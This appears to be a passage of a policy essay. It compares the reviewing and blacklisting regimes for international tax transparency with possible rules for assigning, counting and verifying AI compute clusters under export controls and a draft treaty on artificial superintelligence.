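A company's report helps other governments only if the company's home government collects it and passes it on. Some governments have profited from withholding tax information, because secrecy attracted foreign money to their banks. Since 2009 the G20, the OECD and the EU have tried to change this by reviewing how well each jurisdiction shares tax information and blacklisting the worst performers. A state that hosted unreported clusters would create a similar problem for a compute agreement.

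### Exchange on request and automatic exchange

The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, hosted by the OECD, has 172 members, according to RegFollower. It reviews them against two standards.

Under exchange on request, one tax authority asks another for information about a particular taxpayer, such as bank records. The information must be "foreseeably relevant" to enforcing tax law, and the authority cannot ask for a list of all its residents with accounts abroad, so it has to suspect someone before it can ask. Johannesen and Zucman (2014) point out in *The End of Bank Secrecy?* that the United States made only 894 requests between 2006 and 2010 under more than 80 treaties. By comparison, a single Swiss bank had admitted to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

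Under the OECD's Common Reporting Standard, tax authorities exchange account data automatically, whether or not they suspect the account holder. Banks identify accounts that belong to foreign residents and report the balances and income each year to the local tax authority, which sends the data to the account holders' home states. The OECD's *Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes* (2025) reports a 2024 total of more than 171 million accounts holding nearly €13 trillion. More than 70 jurisdictions have promised to do the same for crypto-assets, starting in 2027.

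### From a review to a rating

For exchange on request, reviewers first examine a jurisdiction's laws, including whether its tax authority can obtain bank records and find out who really owns a company. They then look at practice, such as how quickly and fully the authority has answered requests. The Global Forum gives each jurisdiction one of four ratings, from "Compliant" to "Non-Compliant". Between 2016 and July 2026 it fully reviewed 135 jurisdictions, according to the OECD's *Cook Islands, Namibia and Tanzania receive positive ratings on transparency* (2026). It rated 91% of them Compliant or Largely Compliant, 6% Partially Compliant and 3% Non-Compliant, so about a dozen received one of the two lowest ratings.

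A jurisdiction with a poor rating receives recommendations, which the Global Forum has followed up since 2025 through "enhanced monitoring". The OECD's *New Global Forum report highlights global progress on transparency* (2026) counts 39 jurisdictions in this process. Any of them that makes no material progress on a recommendation for more than three years must submit a schedule and report annually. The OECD's *Enhanced Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Standard on Transparency* (2026) lists 17 such recommendations in ten jurisdictions. It also draws on more than 800 comments from 53 members, which know from experience whether a partner answers their requests.

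The Global Forum has no penalties of its own, but the EU uses its ratings to decide which jurisdictions to blacklist. For example, the EU blacklisted Antigua and Barbuda in October 2023 after a negative Global Forum assessment and removed it a year later (Investment International, *EU drops Antigua and Barbuda from tax blacklist*). Reviewers did not confirm that the country had improved until about 14 months after its removal, when the Global Forum's review group approved a new report in December 2025 that rated it Largely Compliant (Antigua News Room, *Antigua and Barbuda Rated ‘Largely Compliant’*). The EU then took it off its "grey list" of jurisdictions that have promised reforms (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU updates its list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes*).

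### The 2009 list and its twelve treaties

The first big push came during the financial crisis. In April 2009 the OECD listed 42 tax havens that did not meet its standard and required each to sign at least 12 treaties to exchange information. The G20 threatened sanctions against those that refused. Within five days every haven had promised to comply, and by the end of the year they had signed more than 300 treaties.

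Any treaty counted toward the threshold, whoever the partner was, so one with Greenland or the Faroe Islands counted as much as one with Germany. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, which did nothing to help the countries losing tax. The 52 havens that Johannesen and Zucman studied could all have met the threshold with at most 624 treaties, while a full network covering every possible partner would have needed about 11,000.

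To see what depositors did, the two economists obtained confidential data on bank deposits in 13 havens from the end of 2003 to mid-2011, including, for example, how much money French residents had in Switzerland each quarter. The economists compared pairs of countries that signed a treaty against pairs that did not, allowing for permanent differences between pairs and for shocks that affected all of them.

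A treaty between a country and a haven reduced the deposits that the country's residents held there by about 11%. If tax evaders owned half the money, as the economists assume, their deposits fell by about 22%. But depositors seem to have brought little of this money home. Each additional treaty that France signed raised French deposits by about 1.2% in havens that had no treaty with France, but not in havens that did. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion. Cyprus signed two treaties that met the standard and its deposits grew by 60%, while Guernsey signed 19 and its deposits fell by 15%.

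In one recorded case, an agreement between France and Switzerland to exchange bank information led the wealth manager of one of France's richest people to suggest moving $160 million from Switzerland to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay.

The shift between havens was no longer detectable when the economists also controlled for events specific to each haven in each year. The data do not separate households from companies, and they record only the immediate owner of an account. If a French saver used a Panamanian shell company, the money counted as Panama's, much as a count of chips by title would assign the example cluster to L.

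### What automatic exchange changed

More than 100 jurisdictions, including most havens, joined the Common Reporting Standard, which left fewer places to move money. Economists who studied its first years found that deposits in havens fell, by estimates ranging from roughly a tenth to about two thirds. Menkhoff and Miethe found in 2019 that the initial effect was similar to that of the older treaties. Some evidence suggests that deposits moved to the United States, which has not joined.

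The *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024*, by the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris, is more optimistic about the longer term. It estimates that households' offshore financial wealth was worth about a tenth of world GDP in both 2013 and 2022. Most of this wealth escaped tax in 2013, but only about a quarter did in 2022 in the central scenario, so this form of evasion fell by roughly two thirds. The 2022 figure is uncertain because nobody can observe undeclared wealth directly. The estimate also excludes property, which the Common Reporting Standard does not cover.

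Wider membership and automatic reporting came at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to this improvement. A compute agreement would probably need both. Without automatic reporting, states would have to request records of a particular cluster, which they could do only if they already knew it existed.

### The EU list and its 2026 revisions

The EU adopted its own blacklist in December 2017, with 17 jurisdictions. The Council of the EU's *The EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes* (2017) sets out three groups of criteria. The examples below come from that document and the Council of the EU's *Council conclusions on the revised EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions* (2026):

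| Criterion | Main requirements | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Exchange information automatically and on request, and have agreements covering all EU members | Vietnam, rated below Largely Compliant (2026) |
| Fair taxation | No harmful tax privileges, and no help for structures that attract profit without real activity | Russia, for its regime for holding companies (2026) |
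| Measures against profit shifting | Apply the minimum standards of the BEPS project | United Arab Emirates (2017) |

A zero tax rate alone does not put a jurisdiction on the list. L would risk being listed if it helped companies without staff, like the leasing company in the example, collect profit from activity elsewhere.

A jurisdiction on the EU blacklist cannot receive money from the European Fund for Sustainable Development. Each EU member decides on the larger penalties. In 2019 finance ministers recommended that each member adopt at least one of several tax measures from 2021, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes updated* (2026). These measures include higher withholding taxes and denying tax deductions for payments to listed jurisdictions. Luxembourg, for example, denies deductions for interest and royalties, as Taxand explains.

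Such a measure could be expensive for the example group if P is an EU member and L is on the list. If P stopped the provider from deducting its $800 million rent, the provider's taxable profit would rise from $300 million to $1.1 billion. At P's 20% rate, its tax bill would rise by $160 million a year. But the amount would depend on P's own law, and the European Commission's *EU updates list of non-cooperative tax jurisdictions* (October 2025) still described better coordination of these measures as an ongoing effort.

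The latest revision, on October 9, 2026, left eight jurisdictions on the blacklist: American Samoa, Anguilla, Guam, Palau, Russia, the Turks and Caicos Islands, the US Virgin Islands and Vanuatu. Panama and Vietnam moved to the grey list. Panama had reformed a tax exemption for foreign income, and both had obtained new Global Forum reviews, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tax blacklist shrinks as Panama and Vietnam exit after reforms* (2026). Neither had yet received a new rating.

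Panama is probably the best evidence that an EU listing hurts. Its finance minister said in June that the listing had reduced foreign investment (Bloomberg Tax, *Panama Aims for Removal From EU Tax Haven List by October*, 2026). An economist credits Panama's removal from the list to reforms that followed OECD recommendations (quoted in Cota, *Panama removed from EU’s tax haven ‘blacklist’*, 2026). But Panama had been on the list since February 2020, so the pressure took more than six years to work. Panama also retaliated by restricting European companies' access to public contracts (LatinNews, *Panama remains on EU tax haven list*, 2026).

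### Criticisms and replies

Critics object that the lists spare powerful states. The EU never screened its own members, and International Tax Review's *EU plays it safe with tax blacklist* criticized the first list for leaving out known tax havens. The official *Questions and Answers on the EU list of non-cooperative tax jurisdictions* replies that the list deals with threats from outside and that members already have to follow strict EU rules. This is a fair point about exchange of information, which EU law requires, but it is less convincing about low taxes, which EU members have also used to attract profit.

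The EU's treatment of Türkiye is harder to defend. Türkiye has still not begun automatic exchange of information with one EU member. In February 2026 the Council of the EU repeated a demand it had made in ten sets of conclusions since 2021, but it left Türkiye on the grey list. That same month, the Council put Vietnam straight onto the blacklist because of a poor rating.

The most important exception is the United States. It has not joined the Common Reporting Standard, but the EU has concluded that it meets the conditions on exchanging information, Simmons & Simmons note. Yet the EU blacklists three American territories, each partly because it does not exchange account data automatically. In the EU's defence, the United States does send some account data to other governments under agreements linked to its Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, but it receives more detailed data than it sends.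 The EU may simply have judged that listing the United States would fail, given how Washington has responded to digital services taxes.

Compliance is also a burden for poor countries, which may have few tax officials and little offshore wealth of their own to find. To help, the Global Forum trained more than 20,000 officials and assisted over 110 jurisdictions in 2025, according to the OECD's *Global Forum’s tax transparency capacity building programme reaches new heights in 2025* (2026). The EU also gave developing countries an extra year to meet some of its first deadlines. These measures make compliance easier, but do not give poor countries much say in rules that other governments largely wrote. In *The State of Tax Justice 2026* (2026), the Tax Justice Network hopes that the planned UN tax convention will create a new structure for making such rules.

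Finally, a jurisdiction can meet criteria on paper without cooperating. The 12-treaty threshold is the clearest example. Current reviews are much better because they test what jurisdictions do in practice, but they can't always do so. In the round that gave Antigua its new rating, reviewers assessed the laws of Benin, Cabo Verde and Palau but not their practice, because these countries had handled too few requests to judge, according to Antigua News Room.

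### Reviewing a state that hosts clusters

A compute agreement could use the same two stages. Reviewers would first check whether H's law requires operators to report their clusters, and then whether H's reports match what other members know. P could supply the provider's records, and chip makers' sales figures would show whether the total was plausible. If H had reported no clusters, reviewers would need to confirm that it had none to report, and should not review only its laws, as the tax reviewers did for the three countries with few requests.

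The agreement should also avoid a threshold like the twelve treaties. If a state could qualify by exchanging records with any twelve others, it might choose partners with no chips or developers. Requiring exchange with every member would be safer.

Compute could move to uncooperative jurisdictions, as bank deposits did. Moving 100,000 installed chips would take much longer than moving a bank balance, but a developer can rent chips in another country as soon as capacity is available there. A few uncooperative hosts with spare capacity could therefore take business from states that reported honestly.

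Delisting would have to be stricter for compute than for tax. Antigua left the tax blacklist 14 months before it received its new rating, and in that time a state could complete four consecutive training runs of 100 days. Inspectors should therefore visit a state before members lift any penalty on it.

### Penalties for unreported compute

The EU's tax penalties would not cover the example cluster if members copied them unchanged. They apply to payments to residents of a listed state, but the developer in D pays a company in P, and the rent goes to L. Nobody outside H needs to pay a company in H for the chips. To cover the cluster, members would have to penalise payments for any compute located in H, whoever receives them. If D taxed profit at 20% and refused to let the developer deduct its $1.6 billion payment, the developer would owe another $320 million a year and would probably rent elsewhere.

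| Penalty | When it would hurt | When it would not |
|---|---|---|
| No development finance | H is poor | H is rich |
| No tax deduction for compute in H | H's clusters serve foreign customers | H's own developers use them |
| Members' companies may not run clusters in H | H depends on foreign operators | H can run the machines itself |
| No new accelerators | H wants to expand or replace chips | H has enough chips, makes its own or can smuggle them |
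| No access to foreign banks | H trades heavily with members | H can use banks outside the agreement |

Withholding chips has some advantages over cutting off banks. It affects the activity that the agreement regulates and does little harm to the rest of H's economy, so members might be more willing to use it. H would also have few alternative suppliers outside China, whereas a bank in any non-member state might handle H's payments.

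But chips that are already installed keep working. If H stopped reporting the example cluster the day after it opened, a ban on new chips would have little effect until the old ones wore out or became obsolete, perhaps five years later. Refusing spare parts and software updates might shorten that delay somewhat. Losing access to foreign banks would hurt H within days, even if it never needed another chip. Members therefore probably have more leverage through chip supply over a state that is planning to build, and more through banking over one that already has the chips it wants. Neither would do much against a large state with its own chip makers and banks.

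Members could reduce the problem of installed chips by supplying them in stages. If H received 20,000 accelerators at a time, and each shipment depended on an inspection of the previous ones, it could hide at most 20,000 before the supply stopped. Staged supply would also delay honest buyers, so it would make most sense for states without a record of accurate reports.

Control over chip supply would also repeat the main unfairness of the tax lists. The United States could stop shipments to H, but H could not do the same to the United States. To limit favouritism, members could agree in advance that a failed review automatically suspends shipments. The supplier's government would still have to enforce the suspension, even against an ally.

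## Existing rules for assigning compute, compared with tax

The United States has already tried to use its control over chip supply to limit how much compute other countries have. In 2025, the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It took effect on January 13, though exporters had until May 15 to comply. The rule required a licence to send advanced accelerators to any country, with exceptions that depended on the chips' destination, their owner and the headquarters of the owner's group.

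### Country caps and the headquarters test

The rule's text, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), put countries into three groups:

| Group | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Listed partners | The United States and 18 others, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan | No licence needed if the buyer's group also had its headquarters in a listed country |
| Restricted | Macau and a set of countries that includes China | The Bureau would normally refuse a licence |
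| All others | For example, India and Poland | The Bureau would normally grant licences up to a national cap |

The cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An H100 scores 15,824, so each country could have about 50,000 of them, or twice as many if its government gave the United States security assurances. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one corporate group, needed no licence and, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), did not count towards the cap.

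The text described the cap as an installed base, but the Bureau planned to calculate it by adding up the licences it had granted for each destination since the start of 2025, which left out chips that had arrived earlier.

The cap therefore applied by site, but a buyer's treatment depended on where its ultimate parent was headquartered. A Chinese group could not avoid the restrictions by buying through a German subsidiary. This is almost the opposite of the separate-entity principle in tax, under which a new subsidiary counts as a new taxpayer.

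The two tests could conflict. If an Indian company wanted to build a data centre in Germany, one paragraph favoured approval because the site was in a listed country, but another applied the policy for capped countries because the company's headquarters was not in a listed country. Chips were counted by destination, so these would apparently have counted towards Germany's total, which had no cap.

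### Limits on a group's foreign compute

Large providers from listed countries could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world. It came with three limits, which the rule measured by the combined speed of all the chips that the group owned:

| Compute located | Maximum share | For a group with the equivalent of 1,000,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the United States (American groups only) | 50% | 500,000 |
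| Outside the listed countries | 25% | 250,000 |
| In any one unlisted country | 7% | 70,000 |

The White House summary mentions only the 7% limit and doesn't make clear that it applied to each unlisted country separately.

Companies from any unrestricted country could instead apply for a similar status in one country at a time. By 2027 each approved company could have the equivalent of 320,000 H100s in that country, and these did not count towards the national cap. Two such companies could together have had almost 13 times as much compute as the cap allowed everyone else, so the cap was a poor guide to how much compute a country would end up with.

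The law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the Bureau designed the two kinds of status knowing that one company may own the building, another the chips, and others may guard the site or use the compute. The owner of the chips had to apply, and a separate operator needed its own authorisation. Companies with either status had to report the chips in each of their group's facilities twice a year, and those with the single-country status also had to list their customers.

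The rule restricted what renters could do, although it did not count compute towards the renter's country. Without permission, an authorised provider could not train the most advanced closed models in an unlisted country, or for a customer headquartered in one. It could still rent out capacity for running existing models.

### Rescission in May 2025

Exporters never had to comply with the limits. In May 2025, just before the compliance date, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The older controls on chip sales to China stayed in place. For some other countries, the United States instead made deals with individual governments, including those of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Such a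 deal can set conditions for one buyer, but it doesn't give other states a general rule for counting compute.

There is therefore no evidence on how well companies would have complied with the percentages, or whether the Bureau could have checked them.

### The draft treaty's clusters

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes limiting individual training runs rather than national compute totals. It would ban runs above 10^24 floating-point operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The agreement would need an attribution rule only to decide which state declares a cluster and which state is responsible for a run. Two states declaring the same chips would do little harm as long as the serial numbers matched.

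Under the draft, a set of chips is a covered cluster if its combined speed or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to work on the same jobs. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would qualify. At realistic efficiency, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower training threshold and about two years to reach the upper one.

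This definition does not depend on who owns the chips. Five unrelated companies with 15 H100s each would therefore have a covered cluster of 75 if they networked the chips for one job. This would close the gap in the tax rules against splitting. But if the chips were in five countries, Article V does not specify which state would declare the cluster.

Article V requires each member to register the clusters "within their jurisdiction" within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. The draft's 20 definitions don't include "jurisdiction". Article I refers to members' "borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that jurisdiction can extend beyond borders, perhaps to a state's companies abroad. But the appendix on locating chips has each country search within its own borders. In Article V, "jurisdiction" probably means a country's territory, but the article has no express rule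 for chips that a company owns or rents abroad.

The draft is somewhat clearer about activities. A member must report large training runs by any entity in its jurisdiction, which would include a developer that trains on rented chips in another country. The notes on restricted research give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. Each of the three states would be responsible for the part that took place under its jurisdiction.

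### The example cluster under both

Suppose P is the United States, neither H nor L is a listed country, and each of the cluster's 100,000 accelerators is as fast as one H100. The two sets of rules would treat the states as follows:

| State | Diffusion Rule | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| H (site) | The cluster counts towards H's cap, the group's 7% limit or the owner's single-country limit | H declares the cluster and admits inspectors |
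| L (title) | No separate effect, because the group's parent is in P | No duty, if jurisdiction means territory |
| P (headquarters) | Makes the group eligible for the broad authorisation | Possibly a duty to declare, if jurisdiction covers companies abroad |
| D (renter) | No compute counted, but limits on training | D reports the developer's large runs and prevents banned ones |

Under the Diffusion Rule, the cluster would have been twice H's cap for ordinary licences. Under the broad authorisation, the group could have kept 100,000 H100s in H only if it had more than 1.4 million in total. Moving title to L would not have helped, because the limit covered the chips of all the group's companies.

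Selling the chips to an outside investment vehicle, like the ones that lease hardware to SpaceX, would not have helped much either. As the owner, the vehicle would have needed its own authorisation, and it could not have met the 7% limit if all its chips were in H.

The single-country status in H would probably have been the easiest route, whoever owned the chips. Its limit was due to reach about 100,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025, just enough for the cluster. The limit did not depend on how many chips the owner had elsewhere. If the vehicle was the owner, the provider would have needed the same status as the operator.

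The developer would have needed permission to train one of the most advanced closed models on the cluster, even if D was a listed country, because H was not. Permission was unnecessary only if the renter's headquarters and the cluster were both in listed countries.

Under the draft treaty, ownership of the chips would matter if L was not a member. Transfers of chips to companies outside the member states face a presumption of denial, so the leasing company might not be allowed to buy them. If D was not a member, its developer could still rent the cluster, but international monitors in H would check how the developer used it.

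### Finding the chips and accounting for their use

Both sets of rules depend on somebody being able to find the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* uses Epoch AI's figures to show how much can be learned from public information. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, researchers have traced 15.7 million (78%) to the company that owns them, but have identified the facilities that house only 15%. The search for facilities covered only large, visible sites, so a thorough one would find more. For now, it is easier to learn who owns a chip than where it is, although location is more useful to an inspector.

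Larger data centres are easier to detect. One with about 10,000 H100s draws around 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that is recognisable in satellite images. With 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if a government hid it.

*How to Catch a GPU* also compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations, but only two require compute providers to identify their customers. Most of the proposals would therefore give inspectors a better record of H's role than of D's.

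*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six sources of evidence for checking how compute is used. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

Inspectors could use the sensors to check the developer's declarations. Suppose the developer declares jobs that used 600 million chip-hours in a year, but power readings suggest that the chips were busy for 800 million. Inspectors would then ask about the other 200 million. They could also rerun parts of the declared jobs on trusted chips and compare the results. Baker and colleagues think these methods could eventually work, but several technical problems are unsolved, and people will probably be able to circumvent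 the devices until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, though their effectiveness is unclear.

These checks are meant to establish what ran on the chips, but an agreement would still have to decide which state is responsible for it. *How to Catch a GPU* explicitly leaves aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and it does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement or how members would settle disputes. Tax law has dealt with some of these questions for a century.

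### Who wants the compute counted

Writers on compute agreements often look to arms control for precedents. The notes to the draft treaty cite naval, nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, and Baker and colleagues cite arms control as evidence that rivals can cooperate. Bowler Smith and Le come closer to the tax comparison by applying the permanent establishment test to AI servers, but they do so to determine who may tax the provider rather than to count its chips.

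The biggest problem with the comparison is that a cap reverses the government's incentive. A tax authority usually has a reason to check a company's figures, but under a cap, both H and the provider would prefer a low count. H would probably still want the data centre for the investment and computing capacity, so it would have more reason to undercount the chips than to turn them away.

Tax havens helped foreigners hide money, and other governments had to press them for years before most began to share bank data. Under a cap on compute, any member close to its limit would have a similar reason to withhold information, even if it had cooperated before.

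At least two approaches can weaken this incentive. Under the Diffusion Rule, the supplier's government counted chips from its own licences, so India could not have lowered its total by reporting fewer. The draft treaty has no national caps, so a state that declares more chips doesn't use up an allowance. A government planning a banned training run would still hide chips, and an honest one might resent the inspectors, but neither would gain by arguing that its chips should count towards another state's total.

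A rule can also encourage companies to overstate their compute. The Diffusion Rule limited foreign compute to a share of a company's total, so a company could have placed more chips in H by overstating how many it had at home. The Bureau would have needed to check that reported chips existed, as well as look for unreported ones.

### Chips that inspectors can count

Two tax authorities can agree on every fact about the leasing company and still disagree about its profit, because the profit depends on what rent they think is fair. If H and P disagree about how many chips are in a building, someone can count them. This difference is a strong reason not to copy transfer pricing for a stock of chips.

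Counting chips still requires defining a cluster. Under the draft treaty, three servers with eight H100s each form a covered cluster if they are in one building. If the owner moves them to three separate sites with slow links and gives them unrelated jobs, none of the sites passes the threshold. But the owner can then no longer train one model efficiently on all 24 chips, whereas a multinational that redrafts a lease to move profit gives up very little. Avoidance should therefore be less attractive for compute than for tax, at least while training needs fast connections between chips.

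### Errors that nobody can repay

An error in a compute register could quickly become irreversible. At the efficiency the draft treaty assumes, 100,000 H100s could reach its ban's threshold of 10^24 operations in under three hours, and could complete more than 700 such runs in the 90 days between updates of the register.

Even an accurate register therefore can't prevent a violation. To do that, the draft would require inspectors to approve any run above the lower threshold before it started, and to monitor the chips continuously. Tax authorities, by contrast, mostly examine a company's return after the year has ended.

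An error matters less if the agreement uses compute only to share costs or publish statistics. Members could then correct an old figure much as they would correct a tax payment.

### A few suppliers

Compute is also easier to track than profit because manufacturers' sales records would show how many chips have been made, and there are no such records for money. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, TSMC makes almost all the most advanced logic chips. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, and only ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. Inspectors at a few factories could record most new accelerators before any company could hide them. The closest equivalent in tax is banks reporting foreign customers' accounts, but there are thousands of banks.

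Suppliers' records show a chip's first buyer but may miss later transfers, so an agreement also has to track those. The draft treaty's text on black markets estimates that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The Diffusion Rule would have required companies with the broad authorisation to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. It also called for applicants for the single-country status to explain how they would verify that chips had not left the country, for example by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers. The draft treaty would require 14 days' notice and prior approval for any transfer.

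Concentrated supply also makes it easier for one government to impose or abandon a rule alone. The Diffusion Rule covered the whole world and lasted four months. Changing a tax treaty normally requires both countries to agree, which is slow but gives companies more warning.

### Whether use is as hard to place as profit

A critic could reply that chips are easy to assign to a state, but governments usually worry about what people do with them, and use may be as hard to place as profit. A developer in D can direct a run from offices in two countries, on chips in two others, and sell the model everywhere. Dividing that run among states would be much like the old argument over how much of a plantation's profit belonged to Java and how much to Amsterdam.

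Tax authorities can disagree about both the size of a profit and its location. Members of a compute agreement would mainly disagree about location, especially for compute used to answer queries, because the users can change from minute to minute. The total is much less open to dispute than a profit, because a cluster of 100,000 chips cannot deliver more than 876 million chip-hours in a year, however its contracts are written. A training run usually has an identifiable developer that chose the data, started the job and kept the model, so an agreement can assign the whole run to that developer's state without measuring how much each office contributed.

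The reply is stronger when developers work together. Suppose a developer in state D and another in state E jointly train a model with 1.6 × 10^24 operations, and each receives a full copy. If the agreement divided the compute equally, each state would report 0.8 × 10^24, which is below the draft treaty's ban. Yet both developers would have a model that neither could legally have trained alone. Unlike a profit, a model can be shared without either developer getting less of it. For a limit on training, the agreement should therefore test the whole run against the threshold and hold both states responsible for it, even though the states' totals would then add up to more than the compute used.
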